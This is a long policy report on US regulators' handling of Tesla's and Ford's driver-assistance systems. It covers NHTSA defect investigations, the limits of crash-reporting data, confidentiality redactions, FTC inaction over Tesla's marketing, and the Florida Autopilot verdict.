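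Tesla's answers to the 24 requests were due on 12 August. On 5 August the company asked for six more weeks on eight of them, including the one about "Radar Saves Us", and the office agreed the next day (NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026)). The other sixteen, which included the questions about marketing and what customers understand, kept the August deadline. NHTSA does not appear to have published any answers. If Tesla has asked for confidentiality as broadly as it did in 2021, the public version may contain little information.

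The other open FSD case, which concerns traffic-law violations, covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. NHTSA opened it on 7 October 2025 (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). By December the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports of cars that ran red lights, entered the wrong side of the road, or went straight from a turn-only lane.

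The legal theory here differs a little from the one in the fog case, because a driver can see a red light and Tesla can say that anyone who was supervising would have braked. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) therefore asks whether the car showed the driver what it was about to do, clearly and early enough for a person to stop it. If an FSD car waiting at a red light suddenly moves off, the driver, who was right to trust it a second earlier, has perhaps another second to react. Careful supervision might not prevent the violation if the screen gave no sign that the car had misread the light. For each crash, Tesla has to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

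NHTSA also asked about railroad crossings. A week before the case opened, senators had told the agency in a letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2025), that its response to reports of FSD failing at crossings was "deeply insufficient". The timing suggests the letter had some influence, though complaints and crash reports were already coming in and may have been enough on their own.

Tesla's answers were originally due on 19 January 2026. NHTSA granted one partial extension in January, one in February and two in March, the last giving Tesla until 17 April to submit the detailed crash accounts (NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026)). By that date the case was already more than two months past the 120 days that the office allows for a first stage. Tesla and NHTSA both contributed to the delay, Tesla by asking for the extra time and NHTSA by granting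 it. NHTSA had also requested a huge amount of information, including the software version, vehicle location, alerts and their timing, and the driver's steering and pedal inputs for every incident.

NHTSA has closed two other Tesla cases this year. One concerned Actually Smart Summon, which lets an owner call the car across a car park with a phone app. The agency had investigated crashes in which the owner had too little time or too poor a view to stop the car. It closed the case in April 2026, citing low risk, after Tesla had released six software updates, according to NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* (2026). That seems reasonable at parking speeds, and the case shows that an investigation can improve a product without a recall.

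The braking case took far longer, more than four years, and closed in July 2026. By May 2022, NHTSA had 758 reports of 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars braking unexpectedly (NHTSA, 2022). It did not send Tesla a second set of questions until July 2024, and it later gave the company until October to answer some of them (NHTSA, 2024).

### How a slogan becomes evidence of a defect

NHTSA first took up Tesla's marketing of FSD informally. In April 2024 Tesla briefed the agency on a free trial of FSD and stressed that the manual, the screen and a video all told drivers to stay in control. In May Gregory Magno, a division chief in the defects office, replied with seven posts that Tesla had published or shared on X, Musk's social network. One described a man who had let FSD drive him 13 miles to an emergency room during a heart attack. Magno also pointed to a video on Tesla's website of a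 man with his hands on his knees, with a caption saying that he was in the driver's seat only for legal reasons. Krisher quotes Magno as writing that such material could lead people to see FSD as a "chauffeur or robotaxi".

A year later the office tried again. Its director, Tanya Topka, emailed Tesla a list of two statements from August 2025, one of them a promise that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention". She asked whether Tesla still stood by the instruction in its manual that drivers keep their hands on the wheel, and how it reconciled that with its public statements. She requested a reply by 30 September, and NHTSA offered a meeting if the company preferred not to answer in writing.

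NHTSA's July 2026 request raised the same subject, and Tesla must answer it or face penalties. Fourteen of the fifteen statements it lists are posts on X, ten by Tesla and four by Musk. All of them date from October 2024 or later, after Magno had asked the company to revisit its communications. The informal request did not stop Tesla from publishing this kind of material, and NHTSA took more than two years to follow it with a mandatory one.

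NHTSA asked whether each statement matched what the system was designed to do and what the system had done in testing or on the road, whether the statement implied more capability or automation than the system had, and whether Tesla had taken or planned any steps to correct it.

One of the statements is Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", a reply to a post saying that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. If Tesla tells investigators that the claim is accurate, it has to explain the nine crashes and why it needed software to detect when the cameras cannot see. If it says the claim is inaccurate, it accepts that its chief executive told drivers to expect too much, and the question becomes whether the car's warnings corrected that expectation in time. A yellow notice without a chime might be enough for a driver who expects to take over in fog, but it could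 be far too weak for one who believes that FSD handles fog.

Marketing is relevant to a defect case because part of the alleged defect is a failure to warn the driver appropriately, and judging what warning is appropriate requires some idea of what the driver already believes. An engineer can measure how many seconds before impact the alert came on, but whether that was enough time depends partly on whether the driver was watching the road, which may depend on what Tesla had told them.

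The espresso video is similarly relevant to misuse. In the clip, which Musk shared, a driver makes coffee, drinks it with legs crossed away from the pedals, leans the seat back until the steering wheel is out of reach, and remarks that a nap might be possible. Elsewhere in the letter, NHTSA told Tesla to identify all acceptable activities for a driver using FSD and to assess how they affect the driver's ability to step in. If Tesla lists making coffee, it will have to defend that as compatible with constant supervision. Otherwise, its chief executive was promoting misuse to a large audience, and Tesla can hardly argue that it could not have foreseen drivers doing it.

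Tesla can point to disclaimers in its marketing. FSD's name now includes the word "Supervised", the post offering owners their own robotaxi for $99 a month includes the phrase "under your supervision", and a footnote to the website slogan "Drives for You" says that the car is not autonomous. Tesla can also argue that a post will not mislead an owner who has seen the car's warnings hundreds of times. That argument depends on what customers believe, which is presumably why NHTSA asked for the company's research on it.

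The dates are a harder problem for NHTSA. The only death in the file happened in November 2023, and the oldest post on the list is from October 2024, so none of these posts can have influenced that driver. NHTSA does not strictly need to show that they did, because a recall depends on whether the cars pose an unreasonable risk. Recent claims are therefore relevant to how people use FSD now, and the six newer incidents may be closer in time to the posts. But if the case reached a judge, Tesla would surely ask NHTSA to identify a driver who crashed after reading one of the posts, and the agency has not publicly done so.

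### Ford's BlueCruise

NHTSA has put Ford through the same process, though with much less public attention. The agency opened its BlueCruise investigation on 25 April 2024, the day it closed the Autopilot case and about two months after the crash in San Antonio. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in January 2025, after nearly nine months. The analysis covers 129,222 vehicles from the 2021 to 2024 model years, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford’s BlueCruise following fatal crashes*. At the time of the upgrade, NHTSA had four crashes on file, including two that killed three people in total.

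The first stage of the Ford investigation took about half as long as that of the investigation into Tesla's FSD in poor visibility. The comparison is rough because the Ford case involved far fewer cars, both fatal crashes involved the same model, and the NTSB was investigating the same collisions. But the Ford case is evidence that NHTSA does not pursue only Tesla, and it also shows that slow investigations are not limited to Tesla. At the end of March 2026, the agency still had three BlueCruise investigations pending.

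The NTSB's account of the two crashes shows in more detail how a hands-free system can fail. In San Antonio, on the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10. The car ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the Honda. The Ford's driver was looking at the navigation screen, and neither he nor the car braked. In Philadelphia eight days later, another Mach-E was travelling at 72 mph in a 45-mph work zone when it hit a stationary car at about 3:15 a.m. Its driver had been drinking and was probably using her phone.

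Ford monitors drivers with a camera, which is generally a better method than a sensor in the steering wheel. But investigators found that a brief glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction alert, so a driver could look away repeatedly without setting it off. In tests, the camera also could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held up in the same line of sight. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking and set the cruising speed as much as 20 miles an hour above the speed limit.

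Ford told CNN, in a story carried by KVIA, that the board had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", and noted that one of the drivers was drunk. Both points are fair, but they do not settle whether BlueCruise has a safety defect in law, because a system can work exactly as Ford built it and still make too little allowance for drivers who look away. NHTSA relied on that argument in the Autopilot case, and BlueCruise will test whether the agency also applies it to a company whose product name does not suggest a self-driving car.

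### The NTSB's criticism and NHTSA's reply

The board made six new recommendations in March 2026, two of them to Ford. It asked the Department of Transportation for comprehensive guidelines on Level 2 systems, including a maximum speed suited to what each system can do. It asked NHTSA for three rules that would require every new car with partial automation to notify its maker of a serious crash, record what the system was doing at the time, and monitor drivers well enough to keep them from disengaging.

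A defect investigation cannot easily achieve any of this. If NHTSA forced Ford to fix the distraction timer, a rival could keep the same flaw until enough of its customers had crashed for NHTSA to open a case, whereas a standard would bind every maker before the crashes. The board blamed "inaction" by the department and NHTSA for the lack of data-recording requirements, which it said hinders crash investigations and NHTSA's own search for defects. It also faulted NHTSA for missing Congress's deadline for a rule on technology that detects impaired drivers. Missing that deadline is harder to excuse than not having a Level 2 standard, because Congress had already required the rule.

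Thomas Chapman, a member of the National Transportation Safety Board, accused NHTSA of a "lack of leadership" on driver assistance, Shepardson reported for Reuters. The criticism carries some weight because the board has no stake in car sales, although it also doesn't have to write rules that survive lawsuits. NHTSA has done some work on standards, and the board acknowledged that a recent federal standard on automatic emergency braking covers crashes like those in San Antonio and Philadelphia, where a fast car comes up behind a stationary one at night.

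NHTSA's immediate response was to point to its three pending BlueCruise investigations and say it would review the recommendations, according to Shepardson. The board sent its formal letter to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy on 14 April 2026, giving the department until about mid-July to say whether it would act on the recommendations.

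## What do the crash reports show, and what do they leave out?

NHTSA learns about many driver-assistance crashes from the companies that make the systems. Its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires them to report serious crashes, and investigators have used the reports to find possible defects. When NHTSA upgraded its case on FSD in poor visibility, seven of the nine crashes in the file had a report under the order, and the file listed no crashes from owners' complaints. The public data is much less useful for finding out which maker's system is the most dangerous or what happened in a particular crash.

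### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies only to the 106 companies on an attached list, which include car makers, operators of driverless fleets and suppliers such as Bosch and Nvidia. NHTSA expects about 43 of them to report Level 2 crashes. A company must report a Level 2 crash on a US public road if the driver-assistance system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended, and if the crash involved a death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment in any of the vehicles, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car.

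The definitions are broad. "Engaged" includes a driver's failed attempt to switch the system on. A car can also count as involved in a crash without touching anything, for instance if it brakes for no reason and the driver behind swerves into a third vehicle. The company has five calendar days to report after it receives notice of the crash, which can come from a lawsuit, a news story or an owner's phone call, whether or not the company has checked the facts.

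NHTSA's crash reports cover crashes in which driver assistance was in use within the previous 30 seconds, while Tesla uses a five-second window in its own statistics. NHTSA uses the longer window to allow for the handover between car and driver, and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the car are in control.

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The second amendment added a five-day deadline for less serious crashes and revised the definition of "engaged", according to Walters and Watkins (2023) in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*. The third took effect on 16 June 2025. It ended the one-day deadline that had applied to some crashes and the monthly reports that companies had to file even when they had nothing to report. Some people had expected the new administration to repeal the order, according to *NHTSA Announces New Policies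 to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley.

As Consumer Reports pointed out, the 2025 amendment also means that makers no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because the car had to be towed away. If a Level 2 car drifts into a guardrail and has to be towed, its maker doesn't have to report the crash unless an airbag deployed, someone went to hospital, or the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Makers of automated driving systems must still report such crashes.

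NHTSA's reason for dropping minor crashes is that they seldom give investigators anything to act on, and leaving them out frees staff for the serious ones. That makes sense for a scraped bumper but is less convincing for a tow-away crash, because the same software fault might kill someone on a different stretch of road.

### What NHTSA says the data are for

The White House budget office has to approve federal paperwork demands like this one, usually for three years at a time, and it last approved the order's reports on 6 March 2023. NHTSA published its first renewal notice on 4 March 2026, two days before that approval was due to expire. In its second notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published on 26 May, the agency asked for a "reinstatement", so the approval appears to have lapsed. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody has to respond to a federal request for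 information that lacks a valid approval number. A company could in principle have used the gap as an excuse not to report, but reports evidently kept coming, including Tesla's on crashes in July and August.

The second notice describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for defects. NHTSA wrote that it does not currently intend the order to support comparisons between technologies. If a cluster of reports looks suspicious, staff can open an investigation and then ask for mileage and other details, as they did in the July 2026 letter to Tesla.

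Most of the fourteen comments on the first notice supported renewing the order. AAMVA, which represents state motor vehicle administrators, called it the main structured way for NHTSA to get timely, mandatory data on these systems. One commenter wanted NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from the order, but NHTSA refused because the Level 2 reports had informed many investigations. Another raised misleading marketing. NHTSA replied that it uses crash data to judge whether makers design for foreseeable misuse, but that marketing was beyond the scope of the notice. The categories in the public files mostly describe the car, the road and the impact, so they can't show whether a driver had trusted a marketing claim.

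### Why the totals cannot rank car makers

Tesla has reported most of the crashes. It accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes, or about 70 per cent, in NHTSA's first release, which covered July 2021 to May 2022. By August 2025 it had reported more than 2,300 crashes, and 40 of the 43 fatal crashes reported under the order were Tesla's, according to a copy of a Verge article on thevergetoday.pages.dev. Ford's two fatal BlueCruise crashes were presumably among the other three.

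The pace has since increased. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, Electrek, 2026) counted a record 236 Tesla crashes for July 2026, four of them fatal, even though the 2025 amendment had narrowed the definition of a reportable crash. At that rate, Tesla would have about 2,800 crashes a year, roughly three-quarters of the 3,704 Level 2 reports that NHTSA expects annually from all makers.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the page where the agency publishes the data, gives two reasons not to conclude from the crash reports that Tesla's system is the most dangerous. Companies do not have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel. Autopilot was also standard on Teslas for years, so their drivers may have used driver assistance far more than other drivers did.

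The second reason is that makers differ greatly in how they learn of a crash. Some cars send data to the maker almost immediately after an airbag fires. Others record little about whether the driver-assistance system was on and may be unable to transmit what they record, so the maker may hear of the crash only if the owner gets in touch. Even then, it must report the crash only if someone mentions driver assistance or other evidence suggests it was in use, and the order does not require it to look for more information. A company with good data therefore reports more crashes than one with poor data, even if their cars crash equally often.

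Uneven reporting can make the safer system look worse. In a hypothetical case, one maker's cars drive a billion miles with the system on and have 100 reportable crashes. The cars transmit data well, so the maker learns of 90. A second maker's cars drive half as far and also have 100 crashes, but that maker learns of only 10. The second system's crash rate per mile is twice as high, but the published totals show nine times as many crashes for the first.

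Fatal crashes are harder to miss because police investigate them and families sue, so the count of 40 out of 43 is somewhat stronger evidence than the overall totals. But police may not know that driver assistance was on, and if the car kept no record of it, nobody may ever find out. The count shows that many people have died in crashes shortly after a Tesla system was in use, which is reason enough to investigate. It doesn't give a death rate comparable with Ford's or General Motors'.

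### What Tesla keeps out of public view

The order lets companies claim confidentiality for three items: the version of the system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA decided in advance that nothing else on the form is a business secret. To hide part of the written account, a company must bracket the specific words and send a justification. The agency tells companies to keep these claims narrow.

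NHTSA's chief counsel can reject a company's confidentiality claim. But if the company files its paperwork properly, the agency withholds the information the claim covers, which can include the account of the crash, until counsel decides. The agency's data page mentions no deadline for that decision.

In their June 2026 letter, Senators Markey and Blumenthal wrote that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of its crashes, a point they took from Koopman, and asked why NHTSA allows it (Senator Markey's office). NHTSA had already told commenters in May that federal law forbids it to release confidential business information, even to state governments, and that it would keep reviewing what companies had marked. That justifies withholding information when a company's claim is valid, but the senators' complaint was that NHTSA does not seem to test Tesla's claims at all. Tesla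 may have a fair case for hiding some software details from rivals, but it is harder to see why the full account of a crash would be a trade secret when other makers publish theirs.

One effect is that the public may not learn that driver assistance was involved. On 22 August 2026 a Tesla ran off Route 55 in Vineland, New Jersey, crossed the grass median, hit a tree and slid into oncoming traffic, killing the driver of an SUV. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. In *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, Lambert (2026) reports that Tesla gave the driver-assistance system's status to NHTSA as "Verified Engaged". He found no news report that had mentioned driver assistance. He made the link by comparing press coverage with the redacted federal data, which give only the month of each crash, and he could not tell whether the system was Autopilot or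 FSD.

In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) covered further matches of this kind. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reported that two other fatal crashes involved Teslas that had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, and that Tesla redacted the reasons they stopped. Those reasons matter because a car that stops on a freeway may have a defect, or it may be responding correctly to a driver who has passed out.

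NHTSA's investigators can read the full accounts, so redaction does not directly slow a defect case. It mostly affects journalists, researchers, state officials and bereaved families, who might otherwise notice a pattern and press the agency to act.

### Late reports

NHTSA itself receives some crash reports late. It opened an audit of Tesla's reporting on 19 August 2025 (NHTSA), after finding that Tesla had submitted numerous reports months after the crashes. The order in force at the time required most of these reports within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla had sent many of the late reports in a single batch and the rest on a rolling basis. According to the document opening the audit (NHTSA 2025), Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed it.

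On 10 October the agency sent Tesla a list of well over 100 reports that it suspected were late, at least one in twenty of all those Tesla had filed by that August. One of the crashes in the poor-visibility case is on the list. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA asked for the date on which Tesla first had notice of each crash and for a history of system outages since August 2021. It also asked about faulty communication modules in the cars, whether Tesla had finished searching its older data for crashes it had missed, and why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the Independent, a British news site, had covered. Tesla's answers were due on 21 November 2025. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result.

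The case may depend on what counts as notice. The five days run from when a company receives information about a crash, so Tesla could argue that it had no notice while its software was failing to pick crashes out of the data. That would be difficult, because the order's definition covers information received in any form and specifically includes reports from vehicles. Tesla had arguably received any crash data that a car sent to its server, even if nobody read them. It has a much better defence for crashes where a broken module in the car never sent anything.

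Late reports eventually arrive, so they are a less serious problem than the gaps in Tesla's data that led NHTSA to suspect an undercount in the poor-visibility case. Those gaps complicate the usual assumption that Tesla's totals are high because its data are so good. Tesla probably does detect more of its crashes than most carmakers, but it has missed some too.

### The Texas house crash

At about 8 p.m. on 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 was travelling along a residential street in Katy, Texas, that ended at a junction where drivers had to turn right. The car went straight on and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the car had been driving itself. The woman's family sued Tesla, claiming in part that the technology had failed to detect the end of the road and stop.

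Three days after the crash, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, replied on X that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, that the car had reached 73 mph, and that the pedal was still down after the impact. TTNews (2026) reported him as saying that the system was not engaged at the time. NHTSA opened a special crash investigation, one of nearly 50 since 2016 into Teslas suspected of using driver assistance (Emirates 24/7, *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*). On 1 July police arrested the driver for manslaughter (ABC News, *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house*, 2026).

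The NTSB released its first findings on 15 July. *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (NTSB, 2026) reports that the driver had engaged FSD and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent, and that the car was doing more than 70 mph in a 30-mph zone when it crashed. An Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2026) took this to suggest that the software was not to blame.

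That is the most likely reading, and it supports Tesla's account of the pedal. But the NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and the data do not show why the driver floored the accelerator. He may have been reckless or mistaken the accelerator for the brake. If he was confused about what the car was doing, the design of the system could still be relevant. The driver faced a criminal charge and Tesla faced a lawsuit, so each had reason to blame the other, and the recorded pedal data are stronger evidence than either one's account.

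The order requires Tesla to report the crash whatever its cause, because someone died and the driver had been using FSD shortly beforehand. The report would add one fatal crash to Tesla's total, and if Tesla redacted the written account as usual, the public file would not mention the accelerator. It would look much like the report of a crash in which FSD itself drove through the junction at 30 mph while the driver looked at a phone. The public knows about the accelerator because the NTSB chose to investigate the crash.

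"Engaged" therefore means that the system was on, or had been on shortly before, not that it caused the crash. Tesla's report of "Verified Engaged" for the Vineland crash is good reason to ask what the system did, but on its own it does not show that the software steered the car across the median. An override does not always clear the software either, because a driver may grab the wheel or hit a pedal in response to the car's mistake. A total of engaged crashes includes some that the driver caused alone and misses others that the maker never learned of, so it could be too high or too low as a count of crashes the systems caused.

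### Should NHTSA collect mileage and near misses?

Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to make each company disclose much more, including its mileage, the number of vehicles it has deployed, and the data behind any public safety claim. They also wanted companies to report incidents without a crash, such as traffic violations, sudden stops, and cars getting in the way of emergency crews. They argued that a regulator without such data can't check a claim like Tesla's "ten times safer".

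The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a car makers' trade group, objected to the order's broad definitions and to NHTSA's estimate of the work involved, and asked for a deadline of five business days instead of five calendar days. NHTSA turned down both the Alliance and the senators. It kept the definitions and the deadline, and it had already rejected mileage and near-miss reports in its May notice, three weeks before the senators wrote, because they would add to the reporting burden and change the order's purpose.

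The current reporting burden is modest. NHTSA estimates that each Level 2 report takes two hours. Including updates, that comes to roughly 190 hours a year for the average maker, or about five weeks of one person's work, though Tesla files far more reports than most. Tesla already publishes its miles per collision, and NHTSA has ordered it to provide monthly mileage in the poor-visibility case, so one more monthly number would add little work. Reporting mileage would be harder for makers whose cars do not transmit how far they travel with the system on, but they could still report how many cars they have sold with it.

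Mileage data would help most in comparing a maker's own record over time. If Tesla had to report mileage, anyone could tell whether the record in July 2026 came from more driving or from more crashes per mile. Mileage would not make rankings of different makers fair. In the invented example above, dividing by miles gives the first maker 9 reported crashes per 100 million miles and the second only 2, when the true figures are 10 and 20. The published rates would make the worse system look safer, and they would carry more authority than the raw totals do now. The comparison would be fair only if every car could notify its maker of a serious crash, a capability the NTSB asked NHTSA in March 2026 to require.

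The case for near-miss reports is weaker. Companies would have to agree on what counts as a sudden stop or a near miss, and somebody would have to review a lot of video. The makers with the best cameras and logs would again look the worst, probably by a wider margin than they do for crashes. A narrower list of reportable events, such as passing a stopped school bus or running a red light, could work better because each breaks a specific law. NHTSA's traffic-violation case against Tesla depends heavily on complaints from the public about such incidents.

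NHTSA says it plans to turn the order into a regulation, and that the public may then be able to comment on its scope. The current order runs until April 2028.

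## Why has the Federal Trade Commission brought no public case, and have private lawsuits filled the gap?

At the federal level, the FTC, not NHTSA, is responsible for stopping deceptive advertising. Since 2018, consumer groups, two senators and NHTSA have asked the FTC to look into what Tesla tells buyers. By early December 2026 the FTC had announced no case in response. People hurt in crashes have got further in court. In August 2025 a Florida jury awarded about $243 million against Tesla, which is appealing the verdict.

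### Eight years of requests

The first request came on 23 May 2018, when two consumer groups, the Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog, wrote to FTC chairman Joseph Simons. They said Tesla had misled people into thinking Autopilot was safer and more capable than it was, and blamed this for at least two deaths and an injury.

That October, NHTSA asked the FTC whether Tesla had made unfair or deceptive claims about the Model 3's crash safety, a matter unrelated to driver assistance. Tesla had written in a blog post that the Model 3 had the lowest probability of injury of any car NHTSA had ever tested. NHTSA objected that its frontal crash ratings can't be compared between cars that differ in weight by more than 250 pounds, because people in the heavier car fare better in a head-on crash. It also sent Elon Musk a cease-and-desist letter. Tesla's deputy general counsel, Al Prescott, replied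 that the company had made an objective calculation from NHTSA's own data.

The exchange became public only the following year, after a legal non-profit obtained the papers, according to The Verge's *Feds told Tesla to stop 'misleading' the public about Model 3 safety*. NHTSA regarded Tesla as a repeat offender because in 2013 the company had advertised a rating of 5.4 stars on a five-star scale. The referral gave the FTC a complaint from the government's crash-test experts, with the technical argument already worked out, but no public action followed.

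In July 2019 the Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog (2019) appealed to the FTC again, arguing that Tesla's claims were likely to deceive "even diligent consumers". In a letter to the California DMV the same month, the two groups complained that neither agency had acted on their first request and that three Americans were now dead. In August 2021, a few days after NHTSA opened its investigation of Autopilot crashes involving stopped emergency vehicles, Senators Markey and Blumenthal wrote to Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, asking her to investigate how Tesla marketed both Autopilot and FSD.

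Owners have also complained to the FTC. Greg Wester wrote to the agency in August 2022 about his Tesla's unexpected braking and about FSD claims he thought were misleading. He got a call about the complaint from the California attorney general's office, which The Verge reported was looking into Autopilot's safety and marketing. The office may have found him through the FTC, which shares its complaint files with other law enforcement agencies.

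In June 2026, the two senators wrote to NHTSA about Tesla's "ten times safer" figure. That made some sense, because part of their letter concerned crash data that only NHTSA collects. But complaints about bad statistics in advertising are part of the FTC's ordinary work, and the senators had sent the FTC a similar one five years earlier.

FTC investigations are confidential, so none of this proves that the agency did nothing. Public companies often disclose serious investigations to their shareholders, and RTTNews's summary of a Tesla quarterly filing did not name the FTC. It listed requests for information from the Justice Department, NHTSA, the NTSB and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. This is weak evidence that the FTC was not investigating Tesla, since the company also mentioned unnamed federal agencies, which could include the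 FTC.

### Is "Full Self-Driving Capability" deceptive?

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and if it is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they buy or how they use a product. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anybody, or that a particular customer was misled.

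Suppose a buyer ordering a Tesla online in 2020 sees an option called "Full Self-Driving Capability", priced at several thousand dollars. Smaller text says that the features now enabled require active supervision and do not make the car autonomous. The buyer could take the name to mean that the car already drives itself. The small print contradicts that, but the FTC's policy is that accurate text does not necessarily cure a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. Tesla can reply that people read more carefully when buying a car than when buying a cheap product. That is a reasonable argument, but it did not persuade the administrative law judge in California's case, who called the name "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", as EVMagz reported.

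The buyer could also take "Capability" to mean that the car already has the necessary equipment and that the software will follow. The small print does not correct this belief and may encourage it, since "now enabled" suggests that more is coming. Tesla's website also said that cars sold from October 2016 had the hardware needed for full self-driving.

Tesla's claim that its cars had the hardware to drive themselves was untrue for millions of them. On an earnings call in April 2026, Musk conceded that Hardware 3, the computer and cameras Tesla installed from early 2019 to early 2023, cannot drive without human supervision. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reports that he said "I wish it were otherwise" and outlined ways to make it up to the owners. Tesla may have sincerely believed in the hardware when it sold those cars, but that would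 matter little under the FTC's test, because the FTC also expects an advertiser to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

Materiality is the easy part, since customers paid thousands of dollars for the option.

A case against "Autopilot" would be harder because the name is not literally false in the way "Full Self-Driving" is. The FTC would need evidence of what people take it to mean, such as the IIHS survey in which nearly half of respondents thought Autopilot allowed hands-free driving. Tesla's current name, "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", includes a qualifier, so a case against it would be weaker than one against the older name. The claim that FSD is ten times safer looks easier to challenge because it is a specific number, and Tesla would have to show that it had adequate support for it when its executives first used it.

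### Why the FTC may have held back

Deference to NHTSA doesn't explain the FTC's inaction well in the earlier years. A consumer agency with no vehicle engineers might naturally wait while the safety regulator investigates the same product, but NHTSA had no defect case on Autopilot when the consumer groups wrote to the FTC in 2018 and 2019. NHTSA was watching Tesla in other ways, with quarterly meetings and subpoenas for data from particular crashes, according to documents The Verge described. Its referral to the FTC in October 2018 suggests that it thought misleading claims were the FTC's job.

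Another explanation is that the FTC now has a harder time recovering money for consumers. For decades it did so under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it go straight to court for an injunction. In April 2021, the Supreme Court held unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that this section does not let the FTC obtain refunds. The FTC can still get refunds for an ordinary deceptive claim, but it must first win an administrative case, started within three years of the deceptive act, and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

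That deadline matters for Tesla's customers because Tesla stopped fitting Hardware 3 in early 2023. If the FTC began a case in December 2026, it could generally reach back only to December 2023, which would be too late to get refunds for nearly everyone who bought a Hardware 3 car new with the FSD option. The FTC has had Musk's admission since April 2026, but it has probably lost the chance to get those buyers their money back unless Tesla agrees to pay.

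*AMG* cannot explain why the FTC took no public action before 2021, though, and it still does not stop the FTC from seeking an injunction. The FTC has continued to act against car makers without recovering money. In January 2025 it announced a settlement with General Motors, which it had accused of collecting and selling drivers' location and behaviour data without proper consent. The settlement restricted what GM could do with the data and imposed no fine.

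The FTC's case against Volkswagen is the best test of these explanations. In September 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them, which Volkswagen admitted. In March 2016 the FTC sued Volkswagen for advertising the cars as "clean diesel". By the end of June, Volkswagen had agreed in a settlement to spend up to about $10 billion on buying back cars and compensating their owners. In 2020 the FTC reported that owners had received more than $9.5 billion.

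The Volkswagen diesel case shows that the FTC can take on a large car maker and doesn't always step aside when another agency has the technical side of a case. The EPA and California's air regulator handled the emissions violations while the FTC handled the advertising, and all three settled with the company at about the same time. NHTSA and the FTC could have divided a case against Tesla in a similar way.

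The Volkswagen case was much easier, however. The company had confessed, regulators had measurements showing that its claim was false, and every affected car had the same cheating software. Volkswagen had no small print telling buyers that the diesels might not be clean. Tesla denies that its names mislead, has disclaimers to point to and has gone to court to overturn California's ruling, so the FTC would expect years of litigation. The FTC also brought the Volkswagen case under Section 13(b), which then still seemed to let it recover money. In 2016 it could expect billions of dollars for defrauded owners after a few months' work, whereas in 2022 a case against Tesla would have meant a long fight for an order to change some wording.

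That comparison makes a good case that the FTC's priorities explain its inaction, though this is an inference. The agency has a little over a thousand employees to cover both competition and consumer protection across most of the economy, and it has published nothing about how it weighed the Tesla requests. It has stayed silent under chairs appointed by presidents of both parties, which suggests that the cause goes beyond one chair's preferences. This explanation fits the 2018 referral least well, because NHTSA had already done the technical work, the claim was about numbers rather than a name, and *AMG* was still more than two years away.

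### The Florida verdict

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured. McGee settled with the victims, and Tesla went to trial.

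In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, in the first federal jury verdict over a fatal crash involving Autopilot. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which pay for the harm done, was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The two awards total $42.6 million, a third of the full amount of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, meant to punish and deter.

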